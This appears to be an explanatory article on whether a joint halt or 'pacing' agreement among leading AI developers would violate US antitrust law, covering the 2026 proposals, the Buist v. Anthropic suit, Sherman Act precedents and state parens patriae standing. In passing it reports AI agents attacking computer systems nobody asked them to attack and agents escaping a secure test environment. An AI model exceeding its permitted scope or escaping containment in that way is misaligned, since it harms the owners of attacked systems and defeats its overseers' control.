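# State attorneys general and antitrust suits over a joint halt in AI development

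## The proposals for a joint halt and the officials who could challenge them

A joint halt is an agreement among competing developers of artificial intelligence to temporarily stop or slow the development or release of new systems. Supporters want one for safety reasons, but it raises a problem under US antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may deprive buyers of the benefits of competition. The federal government, customers, and the attorney general of any state can challenge such an agreement in court. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and doesn't need federal permission to sue.

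Both the case for a joint halt and the antitrust objection to it start from the fact that competition pushes AI companies to move fast. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that this pressure risks a race to the bottom on safety, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter leading laboratories from cooperating even when cooperation demonstrably does good. Antitrust lawyers, however, see protecting competitive pressure as the purpose of the law.

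### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the Anthropic Institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system designing and building its own successor, and had raised the possibility of a pause that companies would coordinate and verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, replied in June that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

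On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

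The essay sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

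Coordination between companies raises antitrust questions, and Amodei said that some forms of it were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government would not have to take part in the talks, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the essay as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such a waiver would be a promise not to treat those conversations as an antitrust violation. Amodei asked for pacing rather than a stop. As he defined it, pacing lets training and technical progress continue while giving companies adequate time to make their models safe.

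Three rivals answered the same day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, as a dissenter. These replies promise little. Altman's one concrete promise concerned evaluators, whose presence need not slow development, and Musk made no promise.

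On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates of both remarks.

People who favour strong antitrust enforcement were suspicious of the request for a waiver, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. President Trump rejected the whole idea within days. At the end of the month, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

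By November, Amodei had turned to legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing requirement. He described what Anthropic had done in the meantime as voluntary and unilateral. Antitrust law treats unilateral conduct differently from agreements between competitors. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

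OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI leader, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human ability. The limits would move over time, and a company could pass one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. According to The Next Web's November report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposed measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discussed the plan alongside Amodei's under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

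Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. He objected to using perplexity as the measure because, in his view, it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. This exchange is more interesting to an antitrust lawyer than the one in September, because a shared limit on capability also limits product quality, and two direct competitors were publicly discussing where to set it and how to measure it.

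### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, was filed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California. They want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country, and they ask for damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

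The plaintiffs' complaint relies on press reports and named executives' public statements, with no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies of 12 September as the acceptance. Stan reports that they also use the request for a waiver against the companies. They argue that Amodei's request shows that the companies understood the plan as coordination, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent.

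That inference is open to attack, because a company that asks the government for permission before talking to its rivals may simply be trying to obey the law. Lehane's remark looks more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns actual contact between competitors. But companies can work together for weeks without promising each other to slow down, and the remark covers only three of the four defendants. The public evidence against SpaceXAI is thinner.

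The plaintiffs object to private agreement between companies, the "shortcut", as Huamani quotes it, of replacing each company's own accountability with "collective restraint". They do not claim that the safety worries are fake, and they do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. Fortune notes that they also do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

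*Buist* appears to be at an early stage. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling, so the allegations remain allegations.

### Section 1, state statutes and treble damages

The plaintiffs sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890. Section 1 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. The Supreme Court has long confined it to unreasonable restraints, since every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw most of commerce. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that separate businesses made an agreement, written or not, and that it restrained trade unreasonably. A single company acting alone cannot violate Section 1.

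Courts judge reasonableness in two main ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, such as a plain agreement to fix prices, are illegal whatever their effects or motives. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The choice of rule can decide a case, which is why a proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, would have federal agencies issue guidance promising to analyse good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Joint research is easier to defend than a joint halt because research adds to what the companies produce, while a halt restricts it.

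Almost every state also has its own antitrust statute. Many of these use wording close to Section 1, and courts often read them in line with federal decisions, but a state may forbid more than Congress does or allow more people to recover money. A state attorney general can bring federal and state antitrust claims in one complaint.

Treble damages are three times the loss the plaintiff proves. Congress made them the standard award in federal antitrust damages suits, partly to deter violations and partly to encourage injured parties to sue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a joint halt left subscribers paying $20 a month for a service worth $2 a month less than it would have been under competition. Each subscriber would lose $12 over six months. If a state proved that loss for a million residents, the damages would be $12 million before trebling and $36 million after.

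The arithmetic is simple once someone has established the $2. In an ordinary price-fixing case, an economist compares what people paid with what they would have paid without the agreement. But the *Buist* plaintiffs say that a slowdown makes a subscription less valuable. To put a number on that, someone has to estimate how good next spring's model would have been and what the improvement would have been worth to people who never got to use it.

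### State attorneys general and the other enforcers

A state attorney general advises the state government on law, represents it in court, and in most states enforces consumer protection and antitrust law on the public's behalf. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, as does the legislature in Maine and the state supreme court in Tennessee. An elected attorney general may belong to a different party from the governor and may be planning to run for governor. The president cannot appoint or dismiss any state attorney general.

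State attorneys general are separate from the two federal antitrust enforcers. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces the Sherman Act directly, and only it can bring criminal charges under Section 1, which carry fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, enforces a different statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and covers conduct that would violate the Sherman Act.

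| Who can sue | Who chooses them | On whose behalf | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | The president, with Senate consent, for its senior officials | The United States | Criminal penalties, court orders, treble damages for the federal government's own losses |
| Federal Trade Commission | The president, with Senate consent | The public | Orders to stop the conduct |
| State attorney general | Voters, in most states | The state and its residents | Court orders, treble damages, and civil penalties under many state statutes |
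| Private plaintiff | Nobody; a plaintiff needs a suitable injury | Themselves, or a class if a judge approves one | Court orders, treble damages, lawyers' fees |

An attorney general has some practical advantages over the plaintiffs in *Buist*. Federal law lets a state seek damages for its residents without first persuading a judge to certify a class, a step at which many private cases fail. Most attorneys general can also demand documents and testimony before they decide whether to sue, so a state could start from the companies' internal messages instead of the essays and posts that the *Buist* plaintiffs had to use.

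As of early December 2026, no state is known to have sued over a joint halt or announced an investigation into one. Investigations could still be under way, because attorneys general often keep them confidential until they file suit. In *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, Chen (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

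### An example halt in three forms

With no state case to examine, the law is easiest to follow through an invented one. Four leading AI developers, worried about what their next systems might do, stop training and releasing stronger models for six months. They might do so in any of these ways:

- Form A, separate announcements: each developer decides for itself to halt and says so publicly, with no agreement between them.
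- Form B, a signed agreement: the four developers promise one another not to train or release stronger models for six months.
- Form C, a state-supervised plan: the developers make the same promise, but under a plan that a state has approved and actively supervises.

The three forms differ greatly in law, though customers might notice no difference because they wait six months for a better model in each case. Form A consists of four separate halts, which fall outside Section 1. There is a precedent for one company stopping, since Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped a secure test environment. Form B includes the agreement that Section 1 requires, so the companies would have to argue that it was reasonable. Form C brings in state-action immunity, which protects conduct from federal antitrust law when a state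 has clearly authorised it and, if private companies carry it out, actively supervises them.

Form B goes further than anything the companies have publicly proposed. Amodei rejects a pause outright, and OpenAI's plan would let a company move past a limit as soon as it could show adequate safeguards, with no fixed waiting period. But rivals would still set a ceiling together under OpenAI's plan, which is what makes Form B risky. The September statements are harder to classify. The companies endorsed a common aim, and three of them had been in contact for weeks, but the remarks quoted in the press don't specify a date, duration or ceiling. The *Buist* plaintiffs call this an agreement, while the companies will probably argue that it falls under Form A.

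## When a joint halt is an illegal agreement

A state that challenged a joint halt under Section 1 would have to establish three propositions:

1. The developers made an agreement.
2. The agreement restrained competition.
3. The restraint was unreasonable.

If four developers announce separate halts (Form A), the state may fail at the outset because it can't prove an agreement. If they sign a promise (Form B), the agreement is in writing, and the dispute is over whether it was reasonable. The developers would then want to argue that the halt was justified on safety grounds, but Supreme Court decisions going back to 1978 leave little room for that argument.

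### Agreement or parallel conduct

Competitors often do the same thing at about the same time without agreeing to, which antitrust lawyers call parallel conduct. This is lawful. In an industry with few companies, each may act expecting the others to follow, and this "conscious parallelism" is also lawful. Section 1 applies only once the companies have committed to a common plan, though an unspoken understanding is enough.

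The Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) is the main authority on how much a plaintiff must allege. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the regional companies that inherited AT&T's local networks. They alleged that the companies had agreed to obstruct new entrants and to stay out of one another's territories, but they based this only on the companies' similar behavior. The Court held that the trial judge was right to dismiss the case. A complaint must contain enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to suggest that the defendants made an agreement, though it doesn't have to show that an agreement is probable. These plaintiffs had named no specific time, place or person, and each company had obvious reasons of its own to resist newcomers.

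Lawyers call the extra facts that point towards agreement "plus factors". They typically include conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, unusual contact between the companies, and an abrupt change with no other explanation. Plaintiffs can meet the standard, as *Starr v. Sony BMG* (2010) shows. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, revived that suit over the price of digital music because the complaint contained enough facts to suggest that the record companies had agreed.

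Form A looks safe under these rules. Even under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court decision most hostile to safety arguments, a seller who independently holds back until satisfied that a job is well understood faces no antitrust liability.

But a developer that halts alone gives its rivals a six-month lead, whereas each telephone company served its own interest by resisting newcomers. A state would quote the July statement by the companies' own employees about pressure "not to unilaterally slow". If no company can slow down alone without losing ground, and then four stop in the same week for the same six months, an agreement starts to look like the best explanation.

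The developers would naturally answer that their halts had a common cause. If one company's AI agents had just escaped a test environment and done serious damage, each of the others might stop for fear of the same accident or of the lawsuits that would follow. Independent responses to the same event don't amount to a conspiracy. Halts that start on different dates, last for different periods and cover different systems look like separate decisions, especially if each company's internal records show it weighing its own risks.

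### Agreements made in public

Section 1 doesn't require secrecy, so companies can form an illegal agreement in public. The *Buist* plaintiffs rely on this when they treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and an old precedent supports them. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy, without direct evidence that they had agreed with one another, because they knew the plan called for joint action and went along with it.

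An essay that invites rivals to slow down together resembles that letter. The replies of 12 September are less like the distributors' conduct, because the distributors changed the terms on which they supplied films. Until someone delays a model, agreement that the industry should pace itself is only an opinion about policy.

Selective quotation won't supply the missing evidence of an agreement. The *Twombly* plaintiffs relied on a newspaper remark by the head of one telephone company, Qwest, that competing in another company's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar". The Supreme Court noted that this was only part of what he had reportedly said and that the trial judge could consider the full articles. A judge in a case about a joint halt could likewise read all of Amodei's essay, including the commitment Anthropic made regardless of its rivals. Stan reports that the *Buist*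 complaint also stresses that the companies had no waiver, no exemption from Congress and no agency order to act. Those points matter if the companies claim they had permission, but they don't help prove an agreement.

Conditional promises are riskier than general statements. If one developer announces that it will stop for six months provided that three named rivals do the same, and the rivals reply that they will, the four have exchanged promises. A court could easily treat that exchange as Form B, even though nobody has signed anything.

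If the public record contains little evidence of an agreement, a state can demand internal documents before it files suit, and California can also use a state statute with an easier pleading rule. A state needs neither option if the developers have signed a Form B. The engineers in the 1978 case admitted the essential facts because their published code of ethics contained the disputed rule, and four developers with a signed agreement would be in the same position.

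### What customers lose

During the example halt, subscribers can use their current models as much as before, and the price might not change. The developers could even argue that output rises, because chips that would have trained new models can serve existing customers instead.

Felstead nevertheless treats an agreement to delay releases or limit capabilities as a possible output restriction, a category that covers limits on the production, development or availability of a product. An agreement not to release a model fits this category better than an agreement not to train one, because customers could have bought a finished model that a company keeps off the market. If the model was never trained, the harm is lost innovation, and to count that harm a court has to accept that the model would have worked, arrived on time and been better than the last one.

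A state doesn't have to prove that a halt reduces output, because a loss of quality also counts as harm to competition. The best precedent is the Supreme Court's *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers in Indiana wanted to see patients' x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate, and a group of dentists forbade its members to send them. The dentists had jointly withheld a service that their customers wanted, though they hadn't fixed a price or treated fewer patients. The Court held that a refusal to compete over the package of services harms customers just as a refusal to compete over price does. By that reasoning, an agreement to stop improving a product restrains competition even if sales go up.

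But the dentists' case was easier to prove than a case against a joint halt would be. Insurers outside Indiana had little trouble getting x-rays, so the Federal Trade Commission could see what competition would have produced. If all the leading developers stop everywhere, there is no neighbouring market to use for comparison. A state would have to rely on the companies' earlier rate of progress, their internal release plans and whatever developers outside the halt built in the meantime.

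A state would normally also have to define the market, the group of products buyers can realistically switch between. It could choose consumer chatbots, coding tools or the paid access through which other businesses build on a model. It would want a narrow definition, such as the most capable general-purpose models, because four companies might supply nearly all of those. The developers would want a broader one that included older models, freely downloadable models and those of every company that hadn't joined the halt.

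The four defendants' argument for a broad market undercuts their safety case for the halt. If outsiders can replace the leading models within six months, the halt doesn't slow the technology by much, and the safety case is weak. The state, however, concedes that a halt might work when it insists that the four control the frontier.

A plaintiff can sometimes skip most of this analysis by proving actual harm. In the Indiana case, the Supreme Court said such proof can replace an inquiry into market power, because market power is only a way of predicting harm. The Court found it enough that the group had signed up nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, and that for years insurers there couldn't get the x-rays they asked for. A state could make a similar argument if it had documents showing that finished, better models sat unreleased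 for six months.

### Per se, quick look and rule of reason

The per se rule is by far the best outcome for the state, because proving the agreement would establish the violation. Courts reserve this rule for agreements so plainly anticompetitive that judging them doesn't require studying the industry.

The Federalist Society's *NCAA v. Alston and the Future of Antitrust* sets out the usual sequence of proof under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first shows that the conduct harms competition. The defendants may then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff must show that they could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. For Form B, the state would first have to prove a loss of quality or innovation in some market. The developers would then have to identify a benefit of the halt to competition, and the state could reply that a measure such as shared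 testing would have achieved the same benefit without stopping anyone's work.

The "quick look" falls between these two. It applies to an arrangement that doesn't fit a per se category but that, in a phrase Felstead quotes, "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could recognise as harmful. The state can then skip the detailed market study, and the developers have to justify the halt at once. The boundaries between these approaches are loose. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* describes a broad spectrum on which the amount of proof varies with the circumstances.

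Form B resembles a per se violation because four direct competitors promise to hold back their products, and the promise isn't part of any joint research or joint product. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), a lower court had required proof that a group of lawyers who jointly withheld their services had market power. The Supreme Court reversed, calling the lawyers' action "a naked restraint of price and output."

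However, judges are reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar conduct. In the Indiana case, the Supreme Court declined to treat the dentists' conduct as a per se illegal boycott and said it had been slow to extend the rule where the economic impact wasn't immediately obvious. The Court repeated in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021) that courts should presume the rule of reason applies. No court is known to have ruled on a promise by software companies to stop improving their products because the improvements might be dangerous. A judge would probably examine some evidence before condemning such a promise, though perhaps only in a "quick look" review.

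Even the full rule of reason would help the developers less than it seems, because courts applying it count only benefits to competition, and safety isn't obviously one of them.

### Four failed defences

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public with unsafe structures. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that no finding was necessary.

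The Supreme Court's reasoning in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) leaves little room for a safety defence. The society argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, which the Court called "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress decides whether competition is good for a particular industry, and it has passed exemptions for some, including farm cooperatives and insurance. An exception for potentially dangerous products would effectively repeal the statute, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people.

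A state suing over a joint halt therefore wouldn't have to dispute that advanced AI is dangerous. An attorney general could accept everything in Amodei's essay and still win. The developers' explanation might help the state. The Supreme Court observed that the engineers' bidding ban could protect the public only by holding prices up, so in defending the ban the engineers confirmed that this was its purpose. Similarly, a joint halt gives the companies more time for safety work by stopping them from outpacing one another.

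Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed with the result but thought the opinion went too far, and they would have left more room for professions' ethical rules. AI companies would find it hard to use even that extra room, since they aren't a profession with a tradition of regulating itself.

The Indiana dentists argued that insurers who saw only x-rays would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. A unanimous Supreme Court rejected this as a repeat of the engineers' argument. It also said that the dentists had failed to prove their point, "even if" concern for patients could sometimes justify such a restraint. The Justice Department, in its reply brief, had told the justices that the case did not require them to decide how claims about quality of care should count. A defence lawyer could use those words to argue that the question is still open. It is only slightly open, though, because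 the justices rejected the dentists' argument in principle before they turned to the evidence.

In the same case, the dentists claimed that sending x-rays to insurers was unlawful under Indiana law. The Supreme Court replied that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it's illegal. A developer that believed a rival's training run broke a safety statute could report the rival, but it couldn't use the breach to justify an agreement that everyone should stop.

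The lawyers in the 1990 case represented poor criminal defendants in Washington, DC, and refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held that their social justifications did not make the restraint any less unlawful, and that the aim of obtaining favourable legislation did not protect the boycott. Companies may lobby together for an AI law, but a joint promise to withhold new models until Congress passes one would conflict with this ruling.

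AI developers could say that, unlike the lawyers, they aren't acting for money. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* describes the lawyers' boycott as an attempt to increase profits and contrasts it with a civil-rights boycott that the Supreme Court had protected. But a state could easily find a profit motive in a halt, because each developer saves the cost of training a new model and goes on charging for the old one, with less fear that a rival will make it obsolete.

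*Alston* concerned the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limits on what colleges could give student athletes. The association asked for special treatment partly because its members exist to educate people, and the justices unanimously refused. *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, a commentary by the law firm Constantine Cannon, quotes them describing the request as a plea for "social objectives beyond enhancing competition". The Court ended its opinion by calling the national debate about amateur sport important but not one for it to resolve (Howe, 2021, *In unanimous ruling, court agrees with athletes that NCAA violated antitrust laws*).

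The NCAA also argued that its product was amateur sport, which made its limits on athletes' pay part of what it sold. The Supreme Court said a company can't make a restraint immune by relabelling it as a product feature. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised "AI at a safe pace".

*Alston* was still a better result for the defendants than the engineers' case. The trial judge struck down only the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, and left in place the limits on pay for athletic performance. The association could point to a benefit that antitrust law recognises, because some fans prefer college sport when it differs from professional sport. It also didn't have to prove that its rules were the least restrictive option. It lost on the education rules because they were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". AI developers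 would similarly have a stronger defence if they could argue that safety makes the market work better.

### Safety as a benefit to competition

One defense of a joint halt is that preventing unsafe releases protects demand for every company's products. Customers can't easily tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a careful developer struggles to charge more for its care. A serious accident at one company could also drive customers away from all of them.

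The argument has some support in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). California's dentists had restricted advertisements about discounts and quality, saying this prevented deception. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the Supreme Court recognised that buyers of professional services have trouble making informed choices, and it set aside a ruling against the dentists. But those rules governed what dentists could say about services that patients could still get, whereas Form B withholds the product itself. A state would argue that if buyers' ignorance is the problem, publishing test results would be a less restrictive alternative.

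The customer confidence argument also differs from the reasons people give for a halt. The worst dangers they describe would fall on everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Protecting bystanders may be the best reason for a halt, but it isn't a benefit to competition. So the developers would have to defend the agreement in court on the grounds of customer confidence, which is probably not why they made it.

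Standard-setting offers them a stronger defence. Competitors regularly agree on technical and safety standards, and Felstead notes that federal legislation directs courts to apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop such standards. After football killed 18 players in 1905, President Theodore Roosevelt called a meeting about the rules. The college sports association grew out of that meeting and was at first mainly a standard-setter. Teams can't sell a game unless they agree on the size of the field and how much violence to allow.

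AI companies can't claim as much, because each can build a chatbot without its rivals' cooperation. Still, if every model had to pass a shared test before release, each developer would be free to meet it as fast as it could, and developers would keep competing, partly over who could make a model safe soonest. A ceiling on capability takes away some of that freedom, and a six-month ban on all stronger models takes away nearly all of it. OpenAI's plan for moving limits falls somewhere in the middle.

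### Narrower ways to pause

Researchers considered the antitrust problem well before 2026. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) included an appendix on cooperation and antitrust law. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop comparable work too. Everyone resumes once the tests show that safety precautions are good enough. Felstead's 2025 paper analysed this scheme under US law.

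Alaga and Schuett described four ways of organising the scheme, and Felstead assessed each of them.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to pause | Little concern, if there is no express or implied agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to test, notify and pause | Considerable risk; courts ordinarily treat output restrictions as per se illegal |
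| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells each when to pause | May work like a joint output limit, but with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | Compliance with a law or regulation | No antitrust violation |

Form A corresponds to voluntary pausing, and Form B is a stricter version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement. Their contract would stop work only after a model had failed a test, whereas the promise in Form B applies to every stronger model for six months, whatever the tests show.

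Felstead also examines OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead reasons that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that assistance would presumably need the other company's consent. The two competitors would then have an agreement under which one of them stops competing.

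The auditor version is the private arrangement most likely to survive an antitrust challenge, because it lacks some of the features that make a cartel suspicious. Cartel members decide for themselves how much to hold back to raise profits, whereas here an outsider would decide using fixed tests, and the pause would end when the danger had been dealt with. But even if the developers sign separate contracts, a court could infer one agreement among all of them if each signs because it knows that the others are signing the same terms, much as in *Interstate Circuit*.

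Keeping a joint halt short improves its legal position only a little. The Supreme Court discussed a 1711 English case in which a baker sold his business and promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time and in a limited area. The promise was lawful because it made the business worth buying. Lawyers call such a restraint "ancillary" because it supports another, legitimate transaction. The Court also noted that courts had upheld some marketing restrictions related to product safety, provided they had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served a main purpose of protecting the public. A six-month halt that stands by itself supports no other transaction, so it would still be a naked restraint.

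To use this doctrine, developers would therefore need a real joint project for the pause to support. Sharing safety findings could be one. A company that tells its rivals its new model has failed a dangerous-capability test, and then stops work, could be overtaken. It might stay silent unless they promised to stop comparable work while everyone investigated. The pause would then make the sharing possible, as the baker's promise made the sale possible. A state would respond that the companies could share findings without a pause, under confidentiality rules or through an auditor. It would also ask why a developer whose own model had passed every test had to stop.

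## Parens patriae: on whose behalf a state may sue

An attorney general who can prove that a joint halt is illegal must still show a federal court that the state has a stake in the dispute, a requirement called standing. A six-month halt would mostly affect the people and businesses who use AI models, and the state government is just one customer among many. The doctrine of parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country", lets a state sue over harm to its residents. In federal antitrust cases, the doctrine helps a state seeking a court order much more than one seeking money.

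### What a state has at stake

The leading explanation of the doctrine comes from a dispute over apple picking. Federal law required growers to offer jobs to US workers, including Puerto Ricans, before hiring temporary workers from abroad. Puerto Rico alleged that growers in Virginia had turned away or dismissed its pickers in 1978 and favoured Jamaicans. A trial judge dismissed the suit because it concerned 787 temporary jobs in a population of almost 3 million. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the justices allowed the suit and sorted out the interests that a state can defend:

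- A sovereign interest is the state's interest in governing, which includes making and enforcing its own laws and having other governments recognise its borders.
- A proprietary interest is the kind any owner or buyer has. A state university that pays for AI licences has one.
- A quasi-sovereign interest is the state's interest in the well-being of its residents in general, "both physical and economic". Parens patriae suits depend on this one.

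A state can't sue as parens patriae just to pursue a private party's claim. If a start-up lost a contract because of the halt and the attorney general sued only to recover that company's loss, the state would be a "nominal party" and a judge would dismiss the claim.

The Court set no minimum number of injured residents. It also counted indirect effects, so it considered the stigma of discrimination and unemployment on the island as well as the 787 jobs. As a rough guide, it suggested asking whether the state would probably try to address the injury through legislation if it could. A state challenging Form B, the signed agreement, should meet this standard fairly easily, since people in every state subscribe to chatbots and legislatures already regulate both AI and competition.

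### Georgia's suit against the railroads

States first used the doctrine against sewage, fumes and diverted rivers. Georgia extended it to antitrust law when it sued some twenty railroads in 1944. It alleged that the railroads had fixed freight charges through about sixty private rate-setting bodies. Shipping goods to and from Georgia, it claimed, cost roughly 39 per cent more than shipping similar goods the same distance in the North. Georgia said this kept its economy agricultural and "in a state of arrested development".

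In *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad Co.* (1945), a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Georgia to file a complaint accusing railroads of conspiring to set discriminatory freight rates. Section 16 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust statute of 1914, lets any "person" threatened with loss from an antitrust violation seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The majority held that a state counts as a person and may sue for its people as well as for its own property. It compared such rates to noxious gas spreading over the land. The Court did not decide whether the railroads had conspired.

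A state would ask a federal judge to end a joint halt by suing as parens patriae, on behalf of its residents. The developers could point out that the railroads in *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* were accused of singling out Georgia, whereas a halt treats every state alike. That difference probably wouldn't block the suit, because *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* treats discrimination against a state and damage to its residents' general economic well-being as separate grounds for suing, and either is enough.

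Georgia also asked for damages, but the Court refused to allow them. A federal commission regulated railroad rates, and under an earlier decision a shipper couldn't recover damages for a rate the commission had approved, because the payment would work like a secret discount that competing shippers didn't get. The ruling therefore left open whether a state could ever collect damages for harm to its people.

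### No damages for a weaker economy

Hawaii raised that question when it sued four oil companies for allegedly fixing the price of petroleum products. It sued as a buyer of fuel, and nobody disputed its right to do so. It also sought damages for injury to its whole economy, including higher taxes, lost opportunities in manufacturing and shipping, and slower development.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Hawaii v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1972) rejected the wider claim, for damage to the state's economy. Section 4 of the Clayton Act gives treble damages to a person injured "in his business or property", and the justices read those words as covering only commercial interests. They also objected that a court would have to trace the effect of a price rise through every part of the state's economy to measure the injury. Much of the harm to an economy, as economists measure it, is also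 the sum of harms to individual buyers, who can sue for themselves, so the companies might pay twice. Injunctions don't add up in this way, because "one injunction is as effective as 100".

Justices Douglas and Brennan dissented. Douglas quoted Alabama's argument that economists had models for measuring how gains and losses of money affect a local economy. Brennan relied on a 1906 case in which the city of Atlanta recovered damages for overpriced water pipes. He reasoned that Atlanta's residents ultimately bore that loss, just as Hawaii's residents bore the loss of growth, so difficulty of proof shouldn't determine which loss counts as an injury to property.

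The majority's rule still governs, and it bars the most dramatic claim against a joint halt. An attorney general might commission a study finding that six months without better models had cost the state billions of dollars in output and tax revenue. Even if the study were right, the state could not recover that money under federal antitrust law.

California made a narrower claim in *State of California v. Frito-Lay Inc*. It sought the combined losses of individual consumers, arguing that they couldn't practically sue one by one. This avoided Hawaii's problem of measuring harm to a whole economy, but the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the claim in 1973 and left it to Congress to decide whether to allow such suits.

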